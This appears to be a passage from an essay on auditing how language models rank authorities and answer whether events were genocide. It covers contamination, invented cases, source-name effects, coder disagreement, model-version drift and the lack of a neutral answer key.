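A model may recognise a real event from a few details and answer from what it learned in training, even if the researcher changes every name. An invented event mostly avoids this problem, but a detailed one will still resemble something real, as the Teshi villagers resemble the Rohingya. The model may also treat an obviously fictional case as a classroom exercise and apply the legal definition more carefully than it would for a user who asked about the news.

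Invented authorities have a similar drawback, because "an international court" lacks the ICJ's reputation. Even changing the name used for a source can change a model's preference. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Researchers could repeat the test with the real ICJ and an invented case, as long as they didn't publish the false rulings where a search engine could find them.

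Coders will disagree, especially about answers such as "many experts consider it genocide", which one person may read as a yes and another as only a report of what others think. The audit should report how often they disagreed and whether the weights change under each coder's readings. Automated coding is faster but also makes errors. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) acknowledges that its AI judge could not look up whether a cited source existed or supported the claim. For genocide, a person would need to check the answers' descriptions of judgments and reports against the original documents.

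The results also go out of date. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models that shared a base model but were then trained differently. An update could therefore change how a model ranks authorities even if the news stays the same. Researchers should record the exact model version, the date and any instructions placed before the question, and repeat at least part of the audit after each update.

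No neutral answer key exists for whether an event was genocide. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on scenarios about the right to water that human rights lawyers and practitioners had checked. The models scored only about 50% to 57%, with large differences between repeated runs. Experts would find it much harder to agree on correct answers about Gaza or the Uyghurs. An auditor can check a model's description of a ruling against the ruling's text. For the verdict on genocide itself, the fairest approach is to publish separate scores under several rules, such as accepting any court's ruling or applying the Genocide Convention independently.
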